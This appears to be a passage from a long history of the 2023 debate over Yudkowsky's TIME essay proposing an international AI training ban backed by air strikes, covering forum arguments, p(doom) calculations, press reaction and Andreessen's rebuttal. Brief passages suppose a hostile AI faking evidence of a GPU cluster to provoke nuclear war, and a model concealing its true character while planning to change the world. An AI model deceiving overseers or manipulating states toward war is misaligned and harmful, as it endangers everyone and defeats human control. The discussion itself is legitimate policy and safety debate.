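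Titotal argued first that nuclear blackmail does not work. In titotal's example, Xi Jinping becomes convinced that AI is about to destroy humanity and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research before China bombs the data centers of Silicon Valley. Titotal put the chance that Washington would comply at less than 1 percent. American officials would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums, from China and then from everybody else. They might hide their data centers and speed up AI research in the hope of finding a defence against nuclear weapons. When the six months ran out, China would have to either back down and look foolish, or attack and perhaps start a nuclear war. Titotal admitted that a treaty among many nations would be different, but if a nuclear-armed country refused to sign and diplomacy failed, the same problem would return.

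RobertM replied that a blackmailer wants to extract something and can always come back for more, whereas the allies would want only a world without data centers above a certain size. He thought leaders would be much more likely to understand this in a world that had managed to pass such a treaty. Daniel_Eth added that nobody was proposing to start with bombs. He imagined governments asking nicely, then trying diplomacy, sanctions and military threats in turn, and carrying out the threats only if everything else had failed.

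In answer to RobertM, titotal asked readers to compare two treaties that were identical except that one allowed strikes on nuclear-armed countries. The treaties would differ only if such a country started building GPU clusters, and titotal asked whether the extra clause would help then. Titotal conceded that it might if an AI trained on a cluster the size of GPT-4's had already killed millions of people, since both sides would then regard big clusters as worse than nuclear weapons. Otherwise, titotal argued, the target would see only a foreign power threatening its industry.

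This concession narrows the disagreement considerably. A government as afraid of superhuman AI as the allies are would hardly need threatening, and one that thinks the danger is imaginary would treat the threat as an attack on its sovereignty. The clause would be most useful with governments that believe the danger is real but would be tempted to race ahead, hoping to control the technology themselves. Neither titotal nor the defenders tried to estimate how common such governments would be.

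Titotal next argued that if most countries feared AI enough to risk nuclear war over it, they would have better options than air strikes. They could spend billions or even trillions on alignment research and put the best people in every field to work on it. They could impose sanctions on a country that refused to cooperate, cut its internet access or stop its supply of chips. The danger from AI would also be lower in that world than it was in 2023, so governments would gain less from an air strike.

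Larks, another forum user, answered that the world takes murder seriously and still sends armed police after murderers. Mathers objected that this would justify state violence in response to any threat, while titotal had given reasons specific to this threat. RobertM gave a better reply, writing that a government would obviously try other measures before bombing, but that they work partly because everyone knows what it will do if they fail. That is often true of negotiations but less true of controls on chips, because an alliance that tracked every GPU sold, as Yudkowsky wanted, could stop most of them from reaching a country outside the agreement without threatening anybody. Better tracking would therefore mean that governments had to consider air strikes less often.

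Titotal raised the moral objection soon after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruist causes and was accused of fraud. Since then, titotal wrote, the movement had repeatedly told its members not to do ethically dubious things for good ends. Titotal gave the example of a small country, such as Uganda, that might build an AI to find a cure for a disease plaguing its people. Foreign powers with which it had no treaty would order it to stop and bomb it if it refused. Titotal thought this was wrong even if the foreigners offered compensation.

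RobertM replied that if everyone agreed a project had a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, its builders would be forcing the whole world to play Russian roulette, and others could rightly stop them even if the builders only wanted some unrelated benefit. Daniel_Eth thought that governments could justly enforce rules against weapons of mass destruction on a country that had not signed them, as a last resort, but he acknowledged that governments had used false claims about such weapons to excuse immoral wars.

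The Uganda case challenges the principle more than it challenges Yudkowsky's actual proposal, because a medical project might fall within the exception for biology that he had considered. The moral question remains for any other project whose builders honestly believe it is safe. The allies would be killing people over a risk those people do not think exists, and RobertM's comparison works only if the allies have judged the risk correctly.

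Titotal's last objection was that a hostile AI could exploit the policy. If it wanted to wipe out humanity and could survive a nuclear war, starting one would be an obvious move, particularly while governments were cooperating to limit its resources. It could do this without building a cluster in a nuclear-armed country, by spreading false evidence of one, like the evidence used to argue that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The AI could then wait for the alliance to demand that Russia dismantle a cluster that did not exist.

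Both defenders found this far-fetched. RobertM thought that if such an AI already existed, humanity would be doomed anyway, and that a nuclear war would do the AI considerable harm. Daniel_Eth doubted that an AI able to outwit all of humanity would need this trick. They were probably right about a superintelligence, but a less capable AI could exploit the weakness titotal had found, and so could a human government that wanted its enemies to fight each other. Yudkowsky's policy would begin with "if intelligence says", and governments have been wrong about weapons programmes before, without any AI to mislead them.

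In a reply in May, UriKatz returned to the nuclear risk. He thought a treaty could include a promise never to start a nuclear war over AI and still have plenty of ways to be enforced. He also argued that the defenders could not dismiss nuclear war as unlikely, because somebody continuing AI research, and so triggering the threat, was more probable than AI research killing everyone.

### How the answer depends on p(doom)

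Many participants thought the disagreement depended on how large the risk from AI was. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay wrote that nearly everyone would call his proposals deranged at a risk of about 1 percent, and everyone would support them at 50 percent or more. On the Effective Altruism Forum, justsaying called the plan reasonable above 99 percent and "absolutely insane" below 20. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, replied that even a 15 percent risk of extinction should make people drastically more afraid of AGI than of nuclear war. RobertM thought the proposals could be about right at 10 to 20 percent and told titotal to "run the math" before denying it.

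Nobody has reliable numbers for this, but a made-up example shows how the answer depends on p(doom). Suppose a treaty with a strike clause would cut the risk of extinction by a fifth, compared with having no treaty, but add 3 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. If a nuclear war would be half as bad as extinction, that added risk is as bad as 1.5 points of extinction risk. For someone like Yudkowsky, with a p(doom) of 95 percent, the treaty would cut extinction risk by 19 points, so it is easily worth it. For someone with a p(doom) of 5 percent, it would cut extinction risk by only 1 point, which is not enough to justify the added risk of nuclear war. The two effects balance at a p(doom) of 7.5 percent.

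The balance depends heavily on the nuclear figure. The table shows the gain minus the loss, in percentage points, for three people who differ only in p(doom).

| Added risk of nuclear war | Cost | Net result at p(doom) 5% | At 20% | At 95% | Gain and cost balance at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.5 | +0.5 | +3.5 | +18.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 points | 1.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 | +17.5 | 7.5% |
| 10 points | 5 | −4 | −1 | +14 | 25% |
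| 30 points | 15 | −14 | −11 | +4 | 75% |

Bensinger and justsaying could therefore both be right at the same p(doom), if one expected the treaty to add 3 percentage points to the nuclear risk and the other expected it to add 10. Justsaying asked Bensinger how likely a large nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese data center, and how much of the risk from AGI the strategy would remove. Once people have stated their p(doom), these two numbers matter most, and they are at least as hard to estimate as p(doom) itself.

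The weight given to nuclear war also matters. Yudkowsky would probably set it far below a half, because he expected humanity to survive a nuclear war. With a weight of a tenth, even 30 points of added nuclear risk would count as only 3 points, and the treaty would be worth it for anyone with a p(doom) above 15 percent. People who care mainly about those alive today would set the weight much closer to one.

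The example favors the strike clause by crediting it with everything the treaty achieves. Titotal's comparison of two treaties suggests a fairer test. Suppose a treaty without strikes would already cut everyone's p(doom) by two-thirds, and adding the clause would remove a fifth of what was left, with the same 1.5-point downside. The clause would still lower p(doom) by about 6 points for the person who started at 95 percent. For the person who started at 20 percent, it would lower p(doom) by only about 1.3 points, less than the downside, so that person should prefer the treaty without it.

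Mathers questioned whose p(doom) should go into the calculation. He thought that people who know their estimate is far above that of most experts should be cautious about taking extreme actions based on it, even if they have already tried to correct for the disagreement. Otherwise, he argued, people will take extreme actions that most experts think will do harm. He granted that this objection was weaker against Yudkowsky, who was only making a recommendation to governments that would also hear from experts with more typical views.

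The calculation also changes between the day a government makes the threat and the day it has to carry it out. The 3 points in the example might come from a 10 percent chance that a nuclear-armed country defies the alliance, multiplied by a 30 percent chance that bombing it leads to nuclear war. Once the country has defied the alliance, only the 30 percent remains, and the expected harm rises from 1.5 points to 15. If the strike would still reduce the risk of extinction by a fifth, a leader with a p(doom) of 20 percent who sensibly supported the threat would now have good reason not to carry it out. Other governments can do the same arithmetic, so they may not believe the threat. Kalish answered, drawing on Article 5, that states sometimes do better by binding themselves to a promise that would later look too harmful to keep. NATO's members have spent decades trying to make their promise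 believable with troops, bases and a shared command, and Yudkowsky's alliance would have to start from nothing.

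## The first weeks: public reaction and the split among people worried about AI

Most people who heard about the essay in its first days did so through television, Twitter or a link from a friend. On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, people who already feared AI tried to guess how these newcomers would react to Yudkowsky, and whether he had helped or hurt their own cause.

### From TIME to the White House

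A LessWrong commenter who had been in touch with a TIME staff writer reported that the magazine had asked Yudkowsky to write something. The essay ran in the Ideas section, which another commenter thought carried less weight than a popular blog. But TIME's website listed it among four editor's picks, and the other three came from outside that section. The illustration showed yellow circuits forming a mushroom cloud on a red background, so readers saw a nuclear explosion before they reached the sentence about nuclear risk.

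At the White House press briefing on 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News repeated the essay's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, "It sounds crazy, but is it?" Her answer reminded Zvi Mowshowitz of *Don't Look Up*, the 2021 satire in which officials dismiss astronomers who have found a comet heading for Earth. An Effective Altruism Forum user made the same comparison and hoped events would end better than they do in the film.

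The exchange could encourage either side. The question of extinction had reached the White House a day after the essay appeared, whereas the six-month letter had not brought it there in the week since its date. But Doocy had presented it as something that sounded mad, and Jean-Pierre had no reason to treat it otherwise. One LessWrong commenter thought the exchange was typical of how many people had received the essay. The commenter wrote that listeners outside the field will accept an objection that merely seems coherent, such as that ChatGPT behaves well and anybody can check. The commenter wanted professional politicians, reporters and policymakers to learn the subject and make the case in public.

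By 31 March, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos had begun following Yudkowsky on Twitter. A forum user who had not expected the essay to spread so widely now saw a path to much more money for alignment research, though he added that things could go in any direction. Somebody replied with a link to a February news story about Amazon's partnership with the startup Hugging Face to build a rival to ChatGPT. Bezos may have been interested in AI for reasons unrelated to extinction.

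Readers reacted very differently. One wrote on the forum that they had broken down in tears and felt as they had in early 2020, just before the pandemic lockdowns. A reader on LessWrong assumed that Yudkowsky was being sarcastic to get clicks or had made an April Fools' joke a few days early.

### What people said on Twitter

Two forum users disagreed about whether Twitter disliked the essay. One thought the reaction seemed fine so far. The other suspected that their feeds were very different and posted links to nineteen critical tweets. The first replied that she had searched for the article's address and sorted the results by date, and she still thought hostile responses were a minority. Neither counted properly, and the most widely shared tweets can be hostile even when most tweets are not.

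Mowshowitz thought this had happened. He wrote that many people had gained a new appreciation of the danger, but that the loudest had accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence or had called him the prophet of a doomsday cult. Vice's headline about nuclear war added to the impression. On 1 April, a Twitter thread that focused on the air strikes began to circulate. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of existing AI, shared it on LinkedIn, where it drew hundreds of responses.

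As Mowshowitz summarised it, the economist Tyler Cowen treated Yudkowsky's directness as a sign that he was not so intelligent, apparently because a clever person would have foreseen how people would react to such an essay. Cowen also suggested that people should rethink what intelligence is and what it is good for. Mowshowitz answered that if high intelligence means hiding your real beliefs, Cowen should consider what a highly intelligent AI might do.

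Mike Solana, a technology writer and investor, made two accusations against people in AI safety, first on Twitter and then in a full article. According to Mowshowitz, Solana said that they were going to get somebody killed, and that they did not believe their own warnings, because if they did they would be out killing people. Mowshowitz found it absurd to blame someone both for not committing violence and for violence that others might commit later. The accusations are compatible, since listeners may believe a warning that the speaker does not. But the second one assumes that anybody who believes in the danger must favor murder. Yudkowsky thought that individual violence was wrong and that a treaty might work, so the fact that he attacked no one is not evidence that he was insincere.

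Yudkowsky had faced this accusation before the essay. On 10 February he complained on Twitter of a campaign to pretend that alignment researchers advocated violence. When people objected that he supported the police, he explained that he meant violence by individuals, and that he would back an international treaty against large training runs "with all my heart". His critics were already connecting AI safety with bombs before the essay appeared on 29 March, and its sentence about airstrikes gave them something to quote.

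Roon, a pseudonymous Twitter user with a following among AI engineers, praised the essay's intellectual honesty and said he looked down on people who predicted doom with great confidence but would not say such things outright.

Yudkowsky also spent these days answering hypothetical questions that strangers had designed to make him look bad. Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone may prefer almost any horror if a question offers no other choice, and Yudkowsky felt obliged to answer. A Twitter user called Yosarian2 observed that people ask a rationalist weird trick questions and then act shocked at the replies. Yudkowsky responded that if he ever failed to answer an absurd hypothetical honestly, he would "immediately lose all my magic powers".

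Yudkowsky deleted at least one tweet from this period. According to Devin Kalish, he argued in it that preventing AI would be worth a nuclear war and added an aside about humanity still reaching the stars. Kalish thought the tweet was bad and the aside embarrassing, since the argument did not need it. Mowshowitz compared Yudkowsky's situation to that of a chatbot whose users try new prompts until it says something awful and then publish the result, and wrote that no human would look good under that treatment.

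### Would the essay cost the cause its credibility?

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum was "deeply concerned" for practical reasons. He did not think the essay would work, and if it failed, he expected people worried about AI to lose credibility and find it harder to cooperate with those who took alignment seriously but also wanted to use AI to improve the world. He was less certain of doom than Yudkowsky and less cynical about the leading laboratories, and he suspected calling for faster progress on alignment would persuade more people than opposing nearly all use of AI.

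Titotal worried that if years or decades went by without an apocalypse, everyone who had warned of one might get a reputation as a Luddite or a scaremonger. RobertM replied that this was a guess about public relations and did not seem obviously correct to him. He also disliked people asking how a statement would make the movement look before asking whether it was true.

A LessWrong commenter who had argued the case to programmers on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, said that readers there thought only a crackpot could take an AI apocalypse seriously, so they assumed that companies talked about safety in order to monopolise the market. He put the chance of a treaty on GPUs at basically zero. He thought everyone should instead work on showing a misaligned system harming people, preferably in a simulation. The essay might spoil such a demonstration, he thought, because the public might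 already have dismissed the whole subject as one for crackpots and would shrug even if GPT-6 murdered simulated people. Someone replied that the public would also remember who had given the warning and who had mocked it.

Both predictions depend on what people remember. A warning that proves right can gain authority only if its audience connects it with the later event. An AI cheating or deceiving in a test is far less serious than everyone dying, so a sceptic could accept the test result and still dismiss Yudkowsky.

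Some of the people critics expected Yudkowsky to alienate said that he had. TeddyW, who works on AI, took offense at the claim that many developers believe they are heading for catastrophe and carry on because others would do it anyway. He wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe the prediction at all and worked on AI because they expected it to do good, adding, "We are not the monsters that Yudkowsky makes us out to be." Rob Bensinger of MIRI believed TeddyW was speaking honestly for himself and many others, but said that in his experience plenty of people in the field do think AI is likely to kill everyone and work on it anyway.

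Linch, another forum user, had met nobody working on AGI whose p(doom) was above 50 percent. He said he fairly often talked to people at companies like OpenAI or DeepMind who put it between 0.1 and 10 percent, and that surveys of researchers often produced single-digit figures. This is only one person's acquaintances against another's, but it fits TeddyW's objection better than it fits Yudkowsky's sentence. Linch did not think the lower estimates excused the developers much, because he saw no great moral difference between imposing a 5 percent chance of death on everybody and a 50 percent chance. He suggested that people avoid the thought, or tell themselves that AGI is far off or that somebody else will build it first, much as employees of tobacco companies don't dwell on lung cancer.

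A commenter who knew people at a leading AI laboratory said the prevailing view there was that Yudkowsky had come across as "an unhinged lunatic". The commenter thought he had either wanted everyone to talk about bombs for some very clever reason or badly overestimated his readers. In the commenter's view, the real disagreement was about p(doom), which people who fixated on the bombs never considered.

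One LessWrong user listed changes that would have made the essay more cautious. Yudkowsky would have drawn less attention to himself, cited more conventional authorities and shown that a growing number of respected people were worried. He would have replaced Stockfish with an example that ordinary readers know, kept the demand urgent but vague, with no mention of air strikes, and ended by telling readers what they could do. Most of these changes would not have made the essay less honest, but the vagueness would have, because he thought readers deserved to know what a working ban requires.

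A Russian who read Mowshowitz's post on the essay disliked its example of bombing a Russian data center, and asked whether people there would also support bombing an American one if the United States were the country that refused. Several Americans said yes. The Russian suggested that the post either say so or leave out air strikes, and changed "Russian" to "other country's" when translating it. In the same discussion, a commenter claiming to speak for Chinese opinion wrote that nobody in China's intellectual circles took extinction by AI seriously, and that Beijing would see any treaty as a way to keep China behind because Washington had already restricted chip exports. Yudkowsky had wanted to keep national rivalry out of the matter, but these readers still saw his proposal in those terms.

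### Honesty and the use of an extreme voice

Defenders seldom claimed that governments would adopt the proposal, but they thought the public had a right to hear it. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that researchers had argued for years about whether AI would kill everyone, while most of the public did not know the argument existed. The commenter accused the Future of Life Institute of continuing to hide that argument by phrasing its letter so carefully. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky had told people what mattered to them, that their lives were at stake, and they could now disagree with him if they wished.

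Others thought this exaggerated the secrecy. Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned about AI in the press in 2014, Bill Gates had done so in 2015, and Barack Obama had discussed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with *Wired* in 2016. Another commenter thought nobody would have printed a blunter message before ChatGPT. The institute had softened its letter to win over signatories such as Bengio, and looking for common ground is not deception.

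People also argued about whether Yudkowsky was being honest with readers. A commenter who worked full-time on AI risk objected that no existing argument was rigorous enough to support saying "we are all going to die" without expressing doubt. The commenter also disliked his use of the letter about Nina, because a typical reader could mistake his partner's grief for the general mood among specialists, when Yudkowsky's views were at the far end of specialist opinion.

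A man who had felt the same dread about his own daughter for two years replied that the passage would still leave most readers closer to the truth, because they did not know how seriously many experts took the risk of extinction. He asked whether the critic would demand the same caveats from companies that promise to build AGI safely. The critic said yes, and the man conceded that some caveats would have improved the essay.

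He then volunteered that he wished the essay had never appeared. He thought Yudkowsky was hugely underrated as a thinker but also arrogant and, above all, disliked, so the more the public linked him with the danger, the less seriously they would take it. He wanted someone else to be the face of AI safety. A person who thought nobody else was stating the danger so starkly in public replied, "Who else is gonna write the article?" That was the main difficulty with waiting for a better messenger, because a more likeable expert with a p(doom) of 10 percent could not honestly have written the same essay.

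Two LessWrong users, dxu and Anna, disagreed about Yudkowsky's decision to publish the essay. To dxu it looked like a gamble. Someone who expects disaster on the present course might try something unusual because an unpredictable result could at least be good. But people working on other approaches to alignment had to live with the gamble too, and dxu was annoyed on their behalf. Anna thought Yudkowsky was simply telling people the truth about something they cared about, after years in which supposedly clever strategies had turned out stupid. Anna could be right about his motive even if the effects were as unpredictable as dxu feared.

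Several defenders thought an extreme demand would help more moderate people. One on the Effective Altruism Forum compared AI with climate change, racial justice and animal rights, all of which have activists who believe drastic action is necessary. Scholars of social movements call it a radical flank effect when such activists raise or lower support for the moderates. This commenter believed the little evidence available suggested that they bring the cause more attention and its moderates more support. He also thought AI risk was still so obscure that almost any publicity would help, though he expected that to stop being true within months or years. A LessWrong commenter said moderates had already begun to benefit, because the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein was incorporating Yudkowsky's position into more palatable arguments of his own.

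Raemon, a LessWrong user who broadly agreed with the essay, saw another way it and the six-month letter could work together. Many people on Hacker News suspected that the letter came from companies trying to slow down a competitor. Nobody could suspect that of Yudkowsky, who wanted the shutdown to cover governments and armies as well as companies. Raemon planned to sign the letter anyway, and wanted a further one in which laboratories and governments would promise to stop if enough of the others did. Each signatory could then support a halt without having to stop alone, which Yudkowsky had described as a problem in the industry.

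Another forum user thought people should give up on a common message, because AI affects everybody and too many people were now speaking about it for anyone to impose discipline. The number of speakers also limited the damage any one of them could do. When there were only a handful of articles on the subject, a bad one might have discredited them all, but by the end of March readers could also hear about the dangers from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, or the historian Yuval Noah Harari. This is a sensible answer to the fear that one article could ruin the whole effort. It is less reassuring about the following months, since journalists still tend to quote the most striking person available.

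### Four friends outside the field

A forum user called lilly sent the essay to four friends. None of them was involved in effective altruism, worked on AI or lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and she had discussed AI risk with only one of them. She described them as "very smart/reasonable" and admitted they were not typical TIME readers, but said they might be the kind of people the movement wanted to reach.

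The first friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone but took seriously that experts thought it might. This friend favored caution and a drastic slowdown until the right safety measures were in place. The second friend thought something powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving was obviously dangerous and wanted safeguards, but found the essay overwrought and lacking an explanation of why an AI would want our atoms. This friend compared reading it to first meeting Descartes's ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the definition of God.

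The third found the essay hard to argue with, mainly because Yudkowsky knew so much more. This friend compared disagreeing with him to an anti-vaccine campaigner arguing with a virologist, and said it seemed obvious to slow down given the uncertainty. The fourth also deferred to his knowledge but thought the tone a little over the top and noticed gaps in the reasoning. This friend still expected AI to improve the world, but acknowledged that this might be optimism bias. They agreed that there should be more safeguards, since there were almost none.

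All four readers wanted more caution and none dismissed the subject, which is slight evidence against the prediction that ordinary readers would recoil. But if only half of all readers would have reacted this way, four picked at random would still all do so one time in sixteen. These four were also lilly's friends, and they knew that somebody they liked wanted their opinion. Nobody sent a calmer article to another four friends, so there is no way to tell whether the bluntness helped, and two of the four complained about it. They also wanted much less than Yudkowsky did. In lilly's summary, they asked for a slowdown or safeguards, and no one endorsed an indefinite ban or mentioned air strikes.

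One forum user, Wil Perkins, objected to the test, saying the essay might put people off effective altruism. Lilly replied that TIME had 1.6 million print readers, that the essay did not mention effective altruism, and that these four had been open to its ideas. She asked others to try the test, and at least one person sent the essay to friends in rural Canada.

### What Yudkowsky told Dwarkesh Patel

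The gap that bothered the second and fourth friends also bothered some LessWrong users. One wrote that Yudkowsky had hardly argued for his central claim and that it was unfair to blame readers who remained unconvinced. Yudkowsky had left out two standard ideas in the field. The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind can be very capable whatever its goals are, and instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals tend to require the same means, such as survival and resources. A defender answered that technical terms would have driven away the average reader. That is true, but Yudkowsky could have explained both ideas in plain words.

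Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Yudkowsky at length on 30 March and released the conversation in April on his podcast, then called the Lunar Society. Patel began by asking why anyone would publish a demand that governments were so unlikely to meet.

Yudkowsky's only evidence of public support was what his friends had reported. When Patel asked whether anyone in government had approached him in a way that suggested they understood the problem, Yudkowsky said no. But he said it would "lack dignity" not to try, echoing his 2022 post. He had watched clever strategies fail for about 22 years and was no longer interested in choosing the perfect moment.

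Patel wanted to save the alarm for a more dangerous model because he was afraid of crying wolf. Yudkowsky doubted that he could pick the right moment, because GPT-4 had already gone somewhat beyond where he had expected the method to take it. Still, he thought it more likely than not that GPT-5 would not end the world. Patel was asking how a campaigner who starts early can keep an audience through years in which nothing terrible happens, but Yudkowsky's answer addressed the risk of waiting too long for certainty.

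Patel then asked whether an AI trained on human writing might start out with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would assume so, and said that an actress who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer does not turn into Buffy. He added that his parents had raised him as an Orthodox Jew, and that he had learned to give the expected answers while taking his real values from science fiction. Patel pointed out that most children keep their parents' religion. Yudkowsky agreed and said this was because religions that lost most of their children did not last. He said a religion brought by aliens would do much worse at keeping children.

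Patel also argued that training tends to favor simpler solutions, and that a system with one character should be simpler than one that hides its character and acts out another. Yudkowsky replied that a language model learns to predict everybody on the internet and to switch between them within a sentence, rather than to be one person. He said a system that could predict him precisely would have to be able to reflect on itself, notice that the world was not as it wished, and plan to change it. He did not trust that it would use these abilities only to imitate him. He conceded that this was "not airtight logic".

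Patel granted that something alien might be going on inside an AI, but said there was a large difference between being wary and having no hope. Yudkowsky accepted that training on human text makes a good outcome likelier, perhaps ten times likelier, but said this meant going from "0%" to "0%". He thought any story in which an AI keeps people happy needs so many special conditions that it has almost no chance of happening. That is persuasive if an AI's goals could be nearly anything, but Patel suggested that human text makes some goals far likelier than others. The actress analogy shows only that a good imitation doesn't prove a shared character.

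TIME's readers saw none of this. The user who posted the interview on the forum found that it had taught them Yudkowsky's views more efficiently than his own writing had. They hoped he would debate Cowen or Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic, and thought he could use some help with public relations.

### LessWrong's moderators and the newcomers

LessWrong had a wave of new members in these weeks, many of whom had not read the site's older arguments. When the site posted the full text of the essay, its moderators allowed debate in the comments over whether a high risk of catastrophe justified Yudkowsky's policy. They directed arguments against the basic idea of AI risk to an open thread for beginners, and were unsure whether arguments about Yudkowsky's level of confidence belonged under the essay. They asked anyone who thought the risk low to engage with the usual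 reasons for thinking it high.

They reasoned that a forum cannot make progress if its members must repeat the same points for every newcomer. Moderators also limited one newcomer, John Kluge, to one comment every three days. He had argued several times that there is no reason to believe a computer program can kill anyone unless somebody explains how it would physically do so, and that an AI nobody can control would be too unreliable for anyone to buy.

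One member worried that people would now mistake disagreement with Yudkowsky for ignorance of his older writings, known as the Sequences, and insisted that someone can understand them and still reject parts of them. Another pointed out that a recent post arguing against doom had earned a good score because its author knew the arguments. Both were probably right. But whether the essay's proposed policy made sense depended largely on p(doom), and under the rule a newcomer with a low estimate had to argue about it somewhere else or show familiarity with the literature first. The discussion under the essay is therefore a poor guide to how outsiders took it.

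### Zvi Mowshowitz's middle position

In early April, Mowshowitz assessed Yudkowsky's beliefs separately from his policy and the way he presented it. He shared most of Yudkowsky's reasons for fear but not his confidence. Much of his hope was that systems with the necessary abilities might be harder to build than people thought. He found it hard to see how things would end well if somebody built them soon. He would much rather the big training runs stopped, but there were limits to what he would sacrifice to stop them.

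He thought the essay contained "the only known sane proposal" for someone who believed what Yudkowsky believed. He himself strongly supported slowing or stopping very large training runs, with a worldwide limit on their size, but he did not think this was humanity's only chance, so he was not sure he would put his effort there. He hoped that governments could enforce such an agreement without bombing anything or turning the world into a surveillance state. He was more optimistic about China than most people he talked to, since a deal would be in its interest. He did not expect everyone to support the proposal, and thought that people who doubted AGI was near had no reason to support it yet.

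Even if he had held all of Yudkowsky's views, he would have written the essay differently. He would have made the same central request for an international ban but left out the sentences about strikes and nuclear risk, accepting that the result would be less stark. He did not call Yudkowsky's choice wrong, however. Boldness had perhaps got the essay into the White House briefing room, and nobody could know in advance which bold statements would attract attention and which would only cause trouble.

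Mowshowitz was harder on Yudkowsky's answers to hypothetical questions. He thought at least two were both mistaken and unwise, even granting Yudkowsky's view of the danger, and that others were correct but foolish to post on the internet. He would have ignored many of the questions, including some where he privately agreed with Yudkowsky's answer, because some people ask them only to get answers they can use against the speaker. Yet he admired Yudkowsky for letting strangers inspect his reasoning this way, and thought the world would be better if more people did it. He feared that opponents would learn to answer any plain statement about extinction by calling the speaker one of those people who want to bomb things.

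Below his post, one reader could not see how answering every trap was compatible with really trying to persuade people. Another thought Yudkowsky owed most of his success to honesty that often looked self-destructive, and that abandoning it just because the stakes had risen would be risky.

Readers also doubted that Yudkowsky could have cut the two sentences. Had he written only "make it illegal", one argued, critics would have asked how anyone could enforce such a law, and somebody else would have had to mention air strikes, which perhaps nobody would have dared to do. This is a fair objection to a vague demand, but Yudkowsky could have named inspections, chip controls and sanctions first and left force for the interview. The same reader predicted that he would lose many opportunities for funding and professional contacts and that people would remember him forever as "the dude who wanted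 airstrikes against AIs", and assumed he had known this when he wrote the essay.

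## From 2023 to early 2025: how the essay was used and remembered

Two months after the essay appeared, other people who feared extinction from AI issued a much milder warning. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence. Signatories agreed that the world should make it "a global priority" to lower the chance that AI wipes out humanity, and should rank this danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy and gave no probability or date.

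The Center's staff explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the worst risks. They hoped a short sentence would make this easier and show worried experts how many others agreed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories who worked in AI. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the chief executives of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so it avoided the false names that pranksters had added to the six-month letter.

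The Center led its announcement with these names rather than Yudkowsky's. The sentence does not contradict his essay, but the signatories placed extinction by AI alongside nuclear war, while he had asked governments to rank it above a full nuclear exchange. The press release also invited readers to think of arms control rather than the missiles Yudkowsky had brought to mind. In that document, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Hendrycks cited the world's cooperation to reduce the risk of nuclear war as a success and said that AI needed the same effort.

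People who put the risk at 1 percent could sign, as could people who put it at 99 percent and chief executives who meant to keep building AI. The list is therefore good evidence that prominent specialists took the risk of extinction seriously, but little evidence of what they wanted done. The signatures of company heads also raised the suspicion that they wanted rules to keep out competitors. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, made that accusation a week later.

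### Andreessen's version of the air strikes

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) compared supporters of AI regulation to supporters of Prohibition. He used economists' distinction between "Baptists", who sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, and "bootleggers", who made money from the ban. In the AI debate, his Baptists were sincere believers in killer AI, and his bootleggers were chief executives who stood to gain from a cartel. He thought that bootleggers usually get what they want from such alliances, and that this was now happening with AI regulation.

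Andreessen wrote that the believers wanted restrictions ranging from a ban on AI development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". He linked to the essay and to a blog post about "lunatics" willing to risk a global nuclear war. He left out Yudkowsky's conditions and presented a risk that Yudkowsky was willing to run as something Yudkowsky's side argued for. Andreessen had just mentioned that some of the believers were "actual innovators of the technology", so a reader could easily conclude that distinguished scientists wanted to bomb data centers.

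The scholar Alan Jacobs published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, in which he objected that Andreessen was treating Yudkowsky's extreme position as the general position of AI's critics. Jacobs had little sympathy for Yudkowsky himself, calling him "pretty weird" and about as far out as an AI critic can get.

Andreessen also used the air strikes to justify attacking the believers' motives. He wrote that he would not normally question why people held a position, but would do so here because this one was so extreme and was "already calling for physical violence". He suggested that some AI builders were confessing guilt to claim credit for the importance of their work, that professional safety experts were "paid to be doomers", and that the rest resembled a cult. He added that cults have trouble stopping short of violence. Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen had already attacked motives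 several pages earlier, when he called the bootleggers venal and manipulative.

Andreessen's substantive objection was that an AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and so cannot want to kill anyone. He also asked what would falsify the believers' prediction, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The second question is hard for Yudkowsky to answer, because he had written that the critical threshold might not be obvious. But Andreessen summarised the other side's answer as "You can't prove it won't happen!", although Yudkowsky had called extinction the most likely result and had said explicitly that he did not mean a remote chance.

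In *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, Shin (2023) reported that Andreessen wrote his essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington". By his own account, he was responding to warnings that officials had begun to take seriously. Yudkowsky's essay was one of those warnings, but Andreessen would probably have spoken out even if Yudkowsky had left out the air strikes, which gave him a vivid example for a case he already wanted to make.

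Summaries that weren't hostile could also be inaccurate. TIME's profile of Yudkowsky later that year described the essay as calling for a total halt and for agreements that would let governments bomb a rogue data center "in the case of violations", but the sentence about strikes was about countries that had never joined such an agreement. By the end of 2023, people could read that he was asking for nuclear war or for ordinary treaty enforcement, and both were wrong.

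### A sceptic who ignored the bombs

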